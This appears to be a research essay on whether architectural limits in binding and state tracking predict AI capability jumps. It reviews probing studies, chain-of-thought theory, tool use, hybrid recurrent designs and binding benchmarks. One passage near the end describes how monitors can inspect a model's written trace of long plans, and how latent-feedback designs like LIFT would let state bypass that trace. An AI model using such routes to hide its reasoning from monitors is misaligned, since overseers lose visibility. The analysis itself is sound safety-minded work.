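Older accounts treated binding as a weakness of neural networks in general. Kanwisher, a psychologist, described it as trivial for systems that manipulate symbols but a serious challenge for connectionist networks, the family that includes today's language models. If that were right, a forecaster could treat the arrival of a new kind of architecture as the warning of a capability jump.

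Evidence against this view comes from comparing models of the same design. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell whether two patches of a picture belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on the large version of DINOv2. On three other vision transformers of the same size, it reached 84.2% for one trained to label pictures, 82.9% for one trained to match pictures with captions, and only 76.3% for one trained to fill in hidden patches. The training task evidently made a large difference to the probe's accuracy.

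Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested the question more directly by training small networks from scratch and varying both the data and the architecture. In their main task, the model has to apply an abstract rule. Each prompt shows three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens that the model must complete with the same pattern. Given "cup, dog, dog" and then "sun, hat", for example, it should answer "hat".

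A model can solve this by representing the roles A and B separately from the tokens that fill them, which is close to what a binding ID does. To detect this, Li and Webb averaged a model's internal numbers at the third token over many ABA examples, and did the same for ABB. On a new prompt, they then subtracted the average for its own rule and added the average for the other. The flip rate is the share of trials in which the model then gives the other rule's answer. A high flip rate means that the model represents the rule in a way that works with any tokens, and relies on that representation.

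For a standard transformer, the flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data:

| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Number of different tokens | 0% with 50 | close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 different tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens that always fill the same role | near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |

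These comparisons aren't equally convincing. The models with few training examples never learned to handle new prompts, so they would be expected to lack the mechanism. The ten rules used patterns of five tokens and the two rules used three, so pattern length changed along with the number of rules. The last row gives the cleanest comparison. Every model in that experiment scored near the ceiling on prompts like those in training, whether or not it had the mechanism. The difference appeared only when Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that tokens which had always been A now appeared as B. With a small vocabulary, models that had relied on the usual roles then failed.

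Changing the architecture had little effect. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, three features of the transformer that seemed likely to matter for this kind of processing. Two of the modified designs reached a flip rate of 100% and the other about 90%. Li and Webb also trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers with no attention. It reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy.

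The results were similar on a task built to test binding. Each prompt gave two entities, each followed by its attribute, and then asked about one of the entities. Both the transformer and the multilayer perceptron reached a flip rate of 100% with diverse data. The rate was 23% for models trained on only five different tokens, and 44% when each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute.

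The prompts were very short, only five tokens in most of these experiments, and the multilayer perceptron had a fixed number of input slots. Li and Webb showed that a network can learn binding without attention, but because their tests were so limited, architecture could still matter in a list of 20 groups or a long document. The reflexive mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found seems to exist because attention can't use later tokens, so architecture probably affects how models bind and where they make mistakes.

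Still, forecasters would get little warning from watching architecture. State tracking at least has a theorem about what a fixed number of layers can do, but for binding, the variety of the training data seems to matter more than the architecture. Even knowing both may not be enough to predict how a model binds. When Li and Webb's models were trained with only 50 or 100 different tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had leveled off, a delay that resembles grokking. Model size can also be misleading. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first mastered the task, while a two-layer one already had 96%, apparently because it was too small to learn the shortcut.

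Anyone with access to a model's internals can measure its flip rate directly. For a closed model, the nearest substitute is to compare its scores on unusual and ordinary pairings. This can reveal that a model relies on familiar associations, but a good score on unusual pairings doesn't prove that it has the mechanism. For example, with 100 tokens and two rules, Li and Webb's transformer handled new prompts well when its flip rate was only 5%.

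## How the limits are lifted or worked around

A developer whose model can't track a changing state can work around the limit without changing the model, by having it write down intermediate results or call a tool that computes them exactly. The more ambitious remedy is to build the next model differently. Most research on these remedies concerns state tracking rather than binding.

### Writing the state down

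How much a chain of thought helps depends on how long it is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared chains that grow at different rates with the length n of the input:

- About log n tokens add little. A list of 1,000 swaps would get about ten, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which so few would help.
- About n tokens let a transformer simulate any machine with a fixed number of states. That covers following five cups through a list of any length.
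- A number of tokens polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, lets it solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

A later survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), lists a stricter result for the shortest chains of thought. A transformer with softmax attention, the kind real models use, is limited to TC0 without a chain of thought, and adding one this short doesn't lift that limit.

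The model can follow the cups by writing down the arrangement after each swap, so that at each step it only needs to look up the latest arrangement and the next swap. The proofs assume an idealized form of attention and a small change to how the layers rescale their numbers. They show that suitable transformers exist, but they don't show that training finds them.

Training does find ways around the limits, at least on small tasks. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers learned problems like the cup game and answered perfectly at every input length when they could write a chain of thought. When the experimenters erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance. The paper also proves that filler tokens can't replace the chain, because the solution depends on the chain's content. However, the chain needn't be readable to people or accurately describe the model's reasons.

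Writing out intermediate steps also makes such tasks easier to learn. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a much better learning guarantee for the light-switch task with these steps than without them. This fits the result of Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose transformer needed far fewer examples when it could write down running totals.

Writing out intermediate steps takes more computation because each token requires another forward pass. Recording the state after each of 1,000 swaps, for example, takes at least 1,000 extra passes. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves minimum chain lengths for several tasks, including the light switch and multiplication. The proofs use a simplified form of attention, and in that setting no amount of training can let a model solve these tasks with a shorter chain. According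 to the paper, some reasoning models have used millions of tokens on a single task.

Errors also accumulate over many steps. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked models for a series of moves that would turn one arrangement into another. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. They argue that the chance of an error rises by about 0.1 percentage points with each step because attention picks out the relevant state less sharply as the text grows. With a starting error rate of about 2%, their formula reproduces all three figures.

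Guo and colleagues think the architecture sets this ceiling, partly because fine-tuning on solutions of ideal length added less than three percentage points. That conclusion seems too strong, because the small transformers in *Ceiling of a Task* had the same kind of architecture and made no errors at any length. The puzzles also required models to find the moves, which is harder than tracking moves they are given.

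### Handing the steps to a tool

A code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, can apply a thousand swaps without a mistake. Guo and colleagues tested twelve models on permutation puzzles. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone and from 76% to 94% with tools.

Many tools don't store anything between calls, though, so the model still has to keep track of the state. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested this by having gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, compute MD5, which turns a text into a 128-bit code called a digest. For a short text, the procedure keeps four numbers and updates them over 64 rounds, and a single wrong bit along the way makes the digest wrong. The model had an exact tool for each operation, but it had to pass the four numbers from one call to the next itself, through 196 dependent calls. Even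 with a 99% chance of getting each call right, it would complete only about 14% of runs correctly.

On one hosting company's servers, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. If errors are independent, that implies roughly one error in 400 calls. Another 71 runs there produced no digest. Counting these lowers the success rate to 20%, although some were development runs that the researchers stopped. On a second company's servers, the same model never produced a correct digest.

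Success depended on the software keeping the model's earlier reasoning in context between turns. When that reasoning was dropped, the model looped or stopped early, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same words into the visible part of the model's messages didn't help, so the model apparently needs them in the same place as in training. Pai and Xian describe a collapse but don't give success rates for each setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

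The most common new error occurred when the model updated the four numbers after each round, which was the one update no tool performed. The model had to move three of the numbers to new positions and put the newly computed one in the gap. In another version of the experiment, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model, which did each calculation three times and returned the majority answer. The failures still came overwhelmingly from the first copy losing track of the numbers. State tracking was therefore still the weak point, even though the system could get through 196 dependent steps.

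### Changing the architecture

Some developers give a model more depth without more parameters by looping, which means running the same layers several times on each token. According to Mozer and colleagues, looping doesn't allow indefinite state tracking, because each new state must still be computed at a greater depth than the last, however often the layers repeat. Carrying a state from token to token avoids this limit only if the update is expressive enough, and the updates in S4 and Mamba aren't.

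Gated DeltaNet, a more recent recurrent design, mixes the numbers in its state in a way that depends on the input. The state is a table of numbers, Sₜ, that stores values under keys:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − cβₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ, with output yₜ = Sₜqₜ.

The current key kₜ is a list of numbers whose squares sum to 1, and vₜ is the value to store under it. The factor αₜ scales down the whole table, and βₜ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old value under this key the model erases. The query qₜ reads a value from the table. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. In the original design, c = 1.

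An eigenvalue is the factor by which an update stretches or shrinks the state in a given direction. In the direction of the key, ignoring the fading, that factor is 1 − cβₜ. In the original design it stays between 0 and 1, so the update can only keep or shrink what is there. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proposed widening the range by setting c = 2. The factor can then fall to almost −1, which lets the update reverse what is there instead of only erasing it.

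For example, suppose two entries in the state are 7 and 3, and the key is (1, −1)/√2, which picks out the difference between them. With c = 1 and βₜ close to 1, the update erases the difference and leaves 5 and 5, so the state no longer shows which entry was larger. With c = 2, it reverses the difference, which swaps the entries to 3 and 7, like the balls in the cup game. Training can still process all the tokens in parallel.

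*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of allowing negative eigenvalues on short programs that repeatedly reassign variables. A hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues stayed close to perfect through 128 updates, but without them it fell to 36%. In a harder task, the model had to track a variable and then use it to look up a bit in a long list. The paper proved that a hybrid can do this at every length, while a purely recurrent model cannot and, assuming the usual conjecture, neither can a transformer. In practice, the hybrid with negative eigenvalues was almost perfect, while the one without them got 57% on the longest inputs, where guessing gives 50%.

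Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), Gated DeltaNet with the wider range scored 45.0% on the three-cup problem and only 1.3% on S5, hardly better than guessing among 120 arrangements. This may be partly because one update can swap only two entries, so a token that stands for a more complicated rearrangement needs several updates. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026), however, found that the wider range raised S5 accuracy under the same training conditions. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) describes a more basic problem. Small errors build up in the state, and models of this family can't shrink them without also bringing different states closer together. The wider range therefore lets a trained model track further but may not remove the limit.

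### Did removing the limit cause a jump?

Merrill and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment on this question when they trained Olmo Hybrid 7B. They based it on Olmo 3 7B, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, had already released. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues, and kept nearly everything else the same, including the training data. If the state-tracking limit had been holding back broader abilities, the hybrid should have done much better than Olmo 3 7B on some tasks.

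What they found was mostly an efficiency gain. The hybrid reached the same loss on ordinary web text with 35% fewer training tokens (loss measures how badly a model predicts text). It reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with 49% fewer. The scores after each stage of training were mixed at first:

| Test area | Olmo 3, pretraining | Olmo Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, mid-training |
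|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid's code score was lower than the transformer's after pretraining, even though state tracking should help most with code, where predicting what a program does requires following its variables. The hybrid scored slightly higher after mid-training, a later stage on more selective data, but that comparison is less controlled because the hybrid's mid-training used a larger batch size and merged two separate runs. When the researchers then trained both models to write long chains of thought, the hybrid did better on MMLU (80.5 against 74.9) but slightly worse on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition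 (55.2 against 57.6). They suspect that training data made for the transformer suited the hybrid less well.

They also trained smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, under fully matched conditions and fitted the usual formula for how loss falls with scale:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With the same exponents for both designs, the only clear difference was in B, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The hybrid's curve has much the same shape and sits lower. The fits imply that a transformer needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, although the larger figure is an extrapolation.

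It isn't obvious why the ability to track swaps should help a model learn chemistry or history. Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation that starts from an existing theory of scaling, in which predicting text consists of a great many separate small tasks. A few are common and most are rare, and a model learns each one once it has seen enough relevant tokens. They add that an architecture can express some tasks exactly and others not, and let ε be the share it can't express. Then B is proportional to

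(1 − ε)ΔT^γ + εΔ′T′^γ.

T is the number of relevant tokens needed to learn a task the architecture can express, and Δ is the resulting reduction in loss. T′ and Δ′ are the same quantities for tasks it can't express, and γ depends on how quickly the tasks become rarer. A model can approximate a task it can't express by memorizing many cases, but this takes more data, so T′ is larger than T. A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε and therefore a smaller B. It can also learn other tasks sooner, because it uses less of its capacity for memorized approximations.

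In this theory, a model acquires each small task suddenly, but the tasks are so numerous that the total loss falls smoothly. The measurements fit best if Δ′ equals Δ, which would mean that a transformer can eventually learn the inexpressible tasks just as well, given more data. If so, removing the limit makes abilities appear earlier but doesn't create any that a transformer could never have approximated, and a forecaster would see a somewhat faster trend with no jump.

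Even the link between the limit and the efficiency gain is uncertain. Hybrids trained without negative eigenvalues scaled about as well as those with them. At 1 billion parameters, the average error on the test suite, in bits per byte, was 0.682 for the transformer, 0.669 for the hybrid with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 for the hybrid without them. Negative eigenvalues therefore made almost no difference here, though they had made a large one on the small programs. Gated DeltaNet may help for an unrelated reason, or it may be more expressive than transformers even in its original form, which is still an open question.

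*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) found that the 7B hybrid's advantage in predicting text was widespread but small. On average, the hybrid gave the correct token about 4% more probability when that token was a content word, such as a noun or main verb, and about 2% more when it was a function word. The advantage almost vanished on long passages that repeated earlier text, where attention can copy. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which of two people had which attribute, a form of binding, while the transformer was better at closing brackets. The hybrid seems to track what a text is about better, but this is far from a sudden new ability.

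Other limits can also persist after a switch to hybrids. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested several hybrid designs and found that none could reliably combine two facts without writing down the intermediate result.

A model can also be called a "hybrid" without having the change that matters for state tracking. Merrill and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 as released hybrids that use this type of layer without negative eigenvalues. *Gated DeltaNet-2* found that allowing negative eigenvalues neither helped nor hurt language modeling and retrieval at 1.3 billion parameters. A developer could therefore add them in a later version with almost no drawback, and the usual benchmarks might not show the change.

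### Feeding back more than a token

A chain of thought sends information from a transformer's last layer back to its first, but only one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, built a transformer called LIFT that also feeds back its probabilities for the most likely next tokens. Training with this feedback would ordinarily require processing the text one position at a time. For most of training, a separate teacher model supplied the feedback instead, so LIFT could process every position at once.

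The S5 tests used two-layer models trained on sequences of up to 16 permutations. An ordinary transformer solved lengths up to 6 and was at chance from 12 onward, even with eight times the usual training. With that same transformer as its teacher, LIFT scored 100% at length 12 and got about half the sequences right at length 16, but it failed on anything longer. With a recurrent teacher, it reached 96% at length 32 and 65% at length 64. The feedback channel made it possible to track longer sequences, and the teacher largely determined how long a sequence the model learned to track.

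As with Olmo Hybrid, LIFT's gain was large on the narrow test but modest in ordinary language modeling. At 1 billion parameters, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 18.8, compared with 19.8 for a transformer trained on the same number of tokens and 19.2 for one trained with the same amount of computation.

### The bare model and the deployed system

A bare model can therefore keep a narrow limit that the deployed system no longer has. An indicator based on tests that don't let the model write would not change when the system gained the ability it was meant to predict. Even a small change can make the difference. In the MD5 results, the same weights failed or succeeded depending on how a hosting company's software handled old reasoning. A forecaster who tests only new releases would have missed this, because no new model came out.

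It makes more sense to test the whole system in its strongest configuration, and to record how many steps it can track and how much computation that takes. The bare model's limit still matters, because it determines how much the model has to write and how many chances it has to make a mistake. It also matters for oversight, because a model that can't carry out many dependent steps in a single pass has to leave some trace of a long plan in its text or tool calls. A monitor could look for that trace, though it may not be readable. Designs like LIFT would weaken this safeguard, because part of the state would pass from step to step without appearing in the text.

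A broader objection is that the limits of today's models are weak evidence about their successors. Theorems about fixed-depth transformers don't apply to models with other architectures, and the systems people worry about most may be built quite differently.

Some of these limits come from parallel training, which developers have strong reasons to keep, rather than from the details of one design. Merrill and colleagues point out that if standard conjectures hold, a model able to solve every polynomial-time problem in one pass could not process long texts in parallel during training. This is only partial reassurance that the limits will last, because negative eigenvalues show that models can still improve within that constraint. The tests, such as the cup game, can also be given to any new model, even one the theory doesn't cover.

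But testing the successor comes too late if it already has the dangerous ability. Earlier warning would have to come from research on small models. The idea of using negative eigenvalues, for example, appeared in November 2024, more than a year before a 7-billion-parameter model used it. Outsiders had this notice because both groups published their work, and they would have none if a company developed a similar change privately.

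## What minimal-pair tests of binding have shown since the Winograd schemas

The test record for binding in AI goes back to 2011, long enough to check whether predictions based on the scores would have come true. The most careful tests use minimal pairs, two items that differ in one controlled respect. For a picture of a brown dog and a black cat, the two items might be "Does this show a brown dog and a black cat?" and "Does this show a black dog and a brown cat?" Both questions use the same words, so a model that only checks for brown, black, dog and cat will answer yes to both.

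### Why a model has to get both items right

A model that ignores the difference between the two items in a minimal pair gives the same answer to both, so it gets one right and one wrong. If the test counts single items, this model scores 50%, the same as a model that guesses. If the test counts only pairs with both items right, a model that guesses independently on two yes-or-no items passes ½ × ½ = 25% of the time, while the model that ignores the difference never passes.

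Scoring by pair also corrects for single-item scores that overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model answers both items correctly in a share p of the pairs and ignores the difference between the items in the rest, getting one of the two right. It passes p of the pairs, but its single-item score is p + (1 − p)/2. A model that scores 90% on single items would pass 80% of the pairs, and one that scores 60% would pass 20%.

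*Winoground* (Thrush and colleagues, 2022) tests models on sets of two pictures and two captions, with the same words in a different order in each caption. One set contrasts plants surrounding a light bulb with a light bulb surrounding plants. The model rates how well each caption fits each picture. It passes one measure if it rates the right caption higher for both pictures, and another if it rates the right picture higher for both captions. Random ratings pass each measure 25% of the time. The group score requires passing both, so the two correct matches must get the two highest of the four ratings. With random ratings, each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the top two, so the chance of passing is 1/6, or 16.7%.

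Some models do worse than that. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports group scores between 8.75% and 13.25% for three models that match pictures with captions. Their ratings probably depend mostly on which objects appear, so they tend to favor the same picture for both captions, which always counts as a failure. These models are much simpler than today's assistants, so the scores don't show what current systems can do.

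### The Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for the Turing test, meant to be easy to score and hard to game. Its items, called Winograd schemas, are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Working out which object the property belongs to is a binding problem, but the grammar doesn't settle it, so the reader also needs to know something about fitting things into containers.

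Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped build the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The rules excluded sentences that simple word associations could solve. For example, a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast would be excluded, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Davis wrote most of the schemas by hand, at about three an hour, and the set most researchers used had only 273 sentences.

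For years, programs barely beat chance. Six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun questions. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the schemas themselves to 2018, at 57.1%. Language models trained on large collections of text, then trained further on similar pronoun problems, reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with around 95% for people.

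The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract brute-force techniques that solved it without any understanding. After models solved the challenge, *Back to Square One* (Elazar et al., 2021) gave three reasons to doubt the progress: lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge leaked from the training text. When the paper corrected for these, the models did much worse.

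Minimal pairs rule out any clue that both sentences share, but they can leave clues in the word that changes. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so the association is enough to identify what "it" refers to. An earlier check by other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences were open to such associations.

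The scoring was also lenient because researchers usually counted sentences one at a time. A model could score 90% while getting both sentences right in only about 80% of the pairs. The leakage is harder to judge. Learning ordinary facts from text is legitimate, but the schemas had been on the web for years, so the training data may also have included the answers.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas does not show that a system has common sense. They wrote in January 2022, when language models still often gave nonsensical answers. Treating the 2019 scores as a sign that common sense had arrived would therefore have been a false alarm. Success on the schemas did show that learning from huge amounts of text worked better than adding knowledge by hand, and learning from text later produced today's general models. But a forecaster would have had to look at how the winning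 systems worked to see this. Scores on other language benchmarks were rising for the same reason, so the schemas added little further evidence.

### A bet on five pictures

A similar dispute began in June 2022, soon after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. It usually drew the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected ordinary progress to fix this. A commenter called Vitor thought that it required an internal model of the world and that truly solving it might be as hard as building general intelligence. They bet $100 on what the best image model could draw on June 1, 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. There were five scenes, each in a set style:

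- stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat that wears a top hat
- digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model had ten attempts at each of the five scenes. Alexander would win if, for three of the scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

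These prompts are not minimal pairs, though most resemble the less expected half of one. That half exposes a generator that relies on which things usually go together. DALL-E 2, for example, put the lipstick on the astronaut. Without the other half, it is difficult to separate skill from luck, especially with ten attempts at each prompt. If each picture has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. A model that weak would pass three or more of the five prompts about 77% of the time, but its chance of getting all five right on the first attempt would be 1 in 100,000.

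| Date | Model | Who judged | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5 of 5 |

Both scores for September 2022 are for the same pictures. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen would not generate people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The ten split evenly on the llama, because some thought the bell looked like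 a globe. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim to have won, and the bet stayed open.

By June 2025, GPT-4o had gotten all five scenes right on the first try, and the writer Gwern, whom both sides had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

### Marcus's reply and Davis's reruns

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the result but not Alexander's broader claim that AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. He pointed out in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that the five prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained on them, or on pictures made to resemble them, without solving the general problem. He also tried new prompts, and GPT-4o failed four times in a row on a prompt for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle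 without wheels. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o was trained on the bet's prompts. But if that training explained the result, the model should have failed on new prompts of similar difficulty, and Marcus himself reports one that it got right, in which a scientist at a nightclub balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. His stage prompt was considerably harder than anything in the bet because it had more figures, several with the wrong number of parts. Alexander found a similar limit when he combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key in one prompt, which GPT-4o didn't get quite right. These results suggest that the model could bind a few attributes reliably but made mistakes as the number grew.

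Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd schemas, ran a more systematic check. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), he repeated 17 prompts that he had given to ChatGPT-4o in November 2024. Each time, the model had three attempts, and Davis told it what was wrong after a failure. In 2024 it failed on 11 of the 17. By July 2025 it failed on only four of those 11, and on one new prompt.

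The model had failed to draw a white bicycle with green wheels in 2024, but it now drew one correctly, along with a gold airplane with purple wings. It still failed on an airplane with eagle's wings in place of its own, a coffee cup full of holes, a bicycle with no wheels and a bicycle with orange pedals. In most of these cases, it drew an object with the wrong parts or one that couldn't work, rather than giving a color to the wrong object. Davis's prompts dated from 2022, so the concern about training data applies to them too. The system was called ChatGPT-4o in both rounds, so the name doesn't indicate how much it had changed.

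Marcus's best-known example is a proper minimal pair: an astronaut riding a horse, and a horse riding an astronaut. His *Image generation* returned to it in June 2025, arguing that the "deep language understanding" Google had promised three years earlier hadn't arrived. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle. Though only one example, the picture shows that a model can reverse the usual roles.

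### Newer tests and their graders

Large sets of prompts give better evidence than a few striking ones, but the software that grades the results can become less accurate as models change. GenEval, a test from 2023, asks for simple scenes, such as two objects in two stated colors, and uses software to grade the pictures. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had people grade them instead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 82.1% when graded by the software and 96.7% when graded by people, although the software had been reasonably accurate for the models of 2022. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar check of its own images, in which GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of the 227 pictures the old grader had failed did match their prompts. A forecaster who relied on the automatic score would have thought a limit remained when it had mostly gone.

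Kamath and colleagues then built a harder test, in which each prompt has three to ten parts (objects, attributes, counts or relations). The best model got 85.3% of the parts right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts. If every part had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, a model would get about 38% of such prompts entirely right, so most of the gap comes from the number of parts. Models were good at objects and their attributes and worse at counts, positions and actions, though many of the remaining attribute errors involved giving an attribute to the wrong object.

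GenEval 2 is already becoming less informative. By September 2026, according to *CAST* (2026), an openly available image model had a nearly perfect score on 150 of the 800 prompts without special training. Researchers have also begun to train on the format. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) built 50,000 practice prompts for GenEval 2 and kept the official ones for testing. For the original GenEval, its practice prompts followed the test's format, though none matched a test prompt. Separating practice prompts from test prompts stops a model from memorizing items, but the model still gets a lot of practice at one kind of task, and keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent this if the template is public.

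In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) looked for what current image models can't do. Their 801 prompts describe pictures such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass needle that points at the setting sun. The strict score counts a picture only if it meets every requirement, and the relaxed score gives partial credit. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professionals rated how well several of the same models followed more ordinary prompts.

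| Model | Expert rating for following the prompt (1–10) | GenOlympiad, relaxed | GenOlympiad, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.48 | 14.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 7.64 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 8.96 | 23.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | not rated | 29.6 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 8.65 | 40.0 | 23.9 |

GPT-Image-1, the generator that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, passed all five of the bet's prompts but meets every requirement on about one in twenty of these. The two tests also differ on when progress happened. The expert ratings rose most with GPT-Image-1.5, while the GenOlympiad scores barely changed. With the next release, the GenOlympiad scores rose more and the ratings rose less.

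GenOlympiad is not a binding test, and many of its prompts require arithmetic, physics or knowledge of the world. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew them, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, with especially large gains on prompts that left a calculation to the model. GPT-6 Astra reached 40.5 by writing code that draws the picture. Much of the difficulty therefore lay outside the image generator, and developers could get around it without improving the generator.

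### Does training on near misses teach binding?

A hard negative is a wrong answer that differs from the right one in a single detail, like the other half of a minimal pair. Developers often train models to reject such answers, and scores on binding tests then tend to rise. For *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (November 2026) trained three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about positions, colors, counts, and how objects and their parts relate. He then tested them on new questions of the same kind, once with the real picture and once with a plain gray one. If a model has become better at reading pictures, its score should rise more with the real picture than with the gray one.

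| Accuracy before and after training | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question, real picture | 48.5% → 51.1% | 53.0% → 59.8% | 52.2% → 52.6% |
| Same kind of question, gray picture | 39.2% → 44.6% | 39.0% → 42.6% | 45.9% → 48.8% |
| Separate test of spatial relations | 57.6% → 60.8% | 62.8% → 85.9% | 63.8% → 69.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 gained more without the picture than with it, so it had mostly learned clues in the wording. LLaVA-NeXT did learn something about pictures, since its accuracy on a separate test of spatial relations rose by 23 points. When Chodavarapu trained it only on questions whose answer was left or right, it still made about two thirds of the usual gain on questions about above and below. But no model gained more than about 3 points on a test that used true-or-false statements instead of multiple choice.

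The color questions come closest to testing attribute binding, and training did not improve accuracy on them in either LLaVA model. Accuracy stayed at 79.0% in LLaVA-NeXT and fell from 73.3% to 72.4% in LLaVA-1.5. These models therefore learned some spatial judgment and some test-taking skill from training on near misses, but showed no sign of learning attribute binding. Larger models might respond differently.

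An early version of the method had a programming flaw that produced a misleading score. LLaVA-NeXT rose to 98.4% on 500 questions about parts and wholes, but it got 99.2% when it couldn't see the pictures. Its counting accuracy on the separate benchmark fell from 63.1% to 12.6%. Someone who saw only the 98.4% would have concluded that the model had overcome a limit.

### What a forecaster would have predicted

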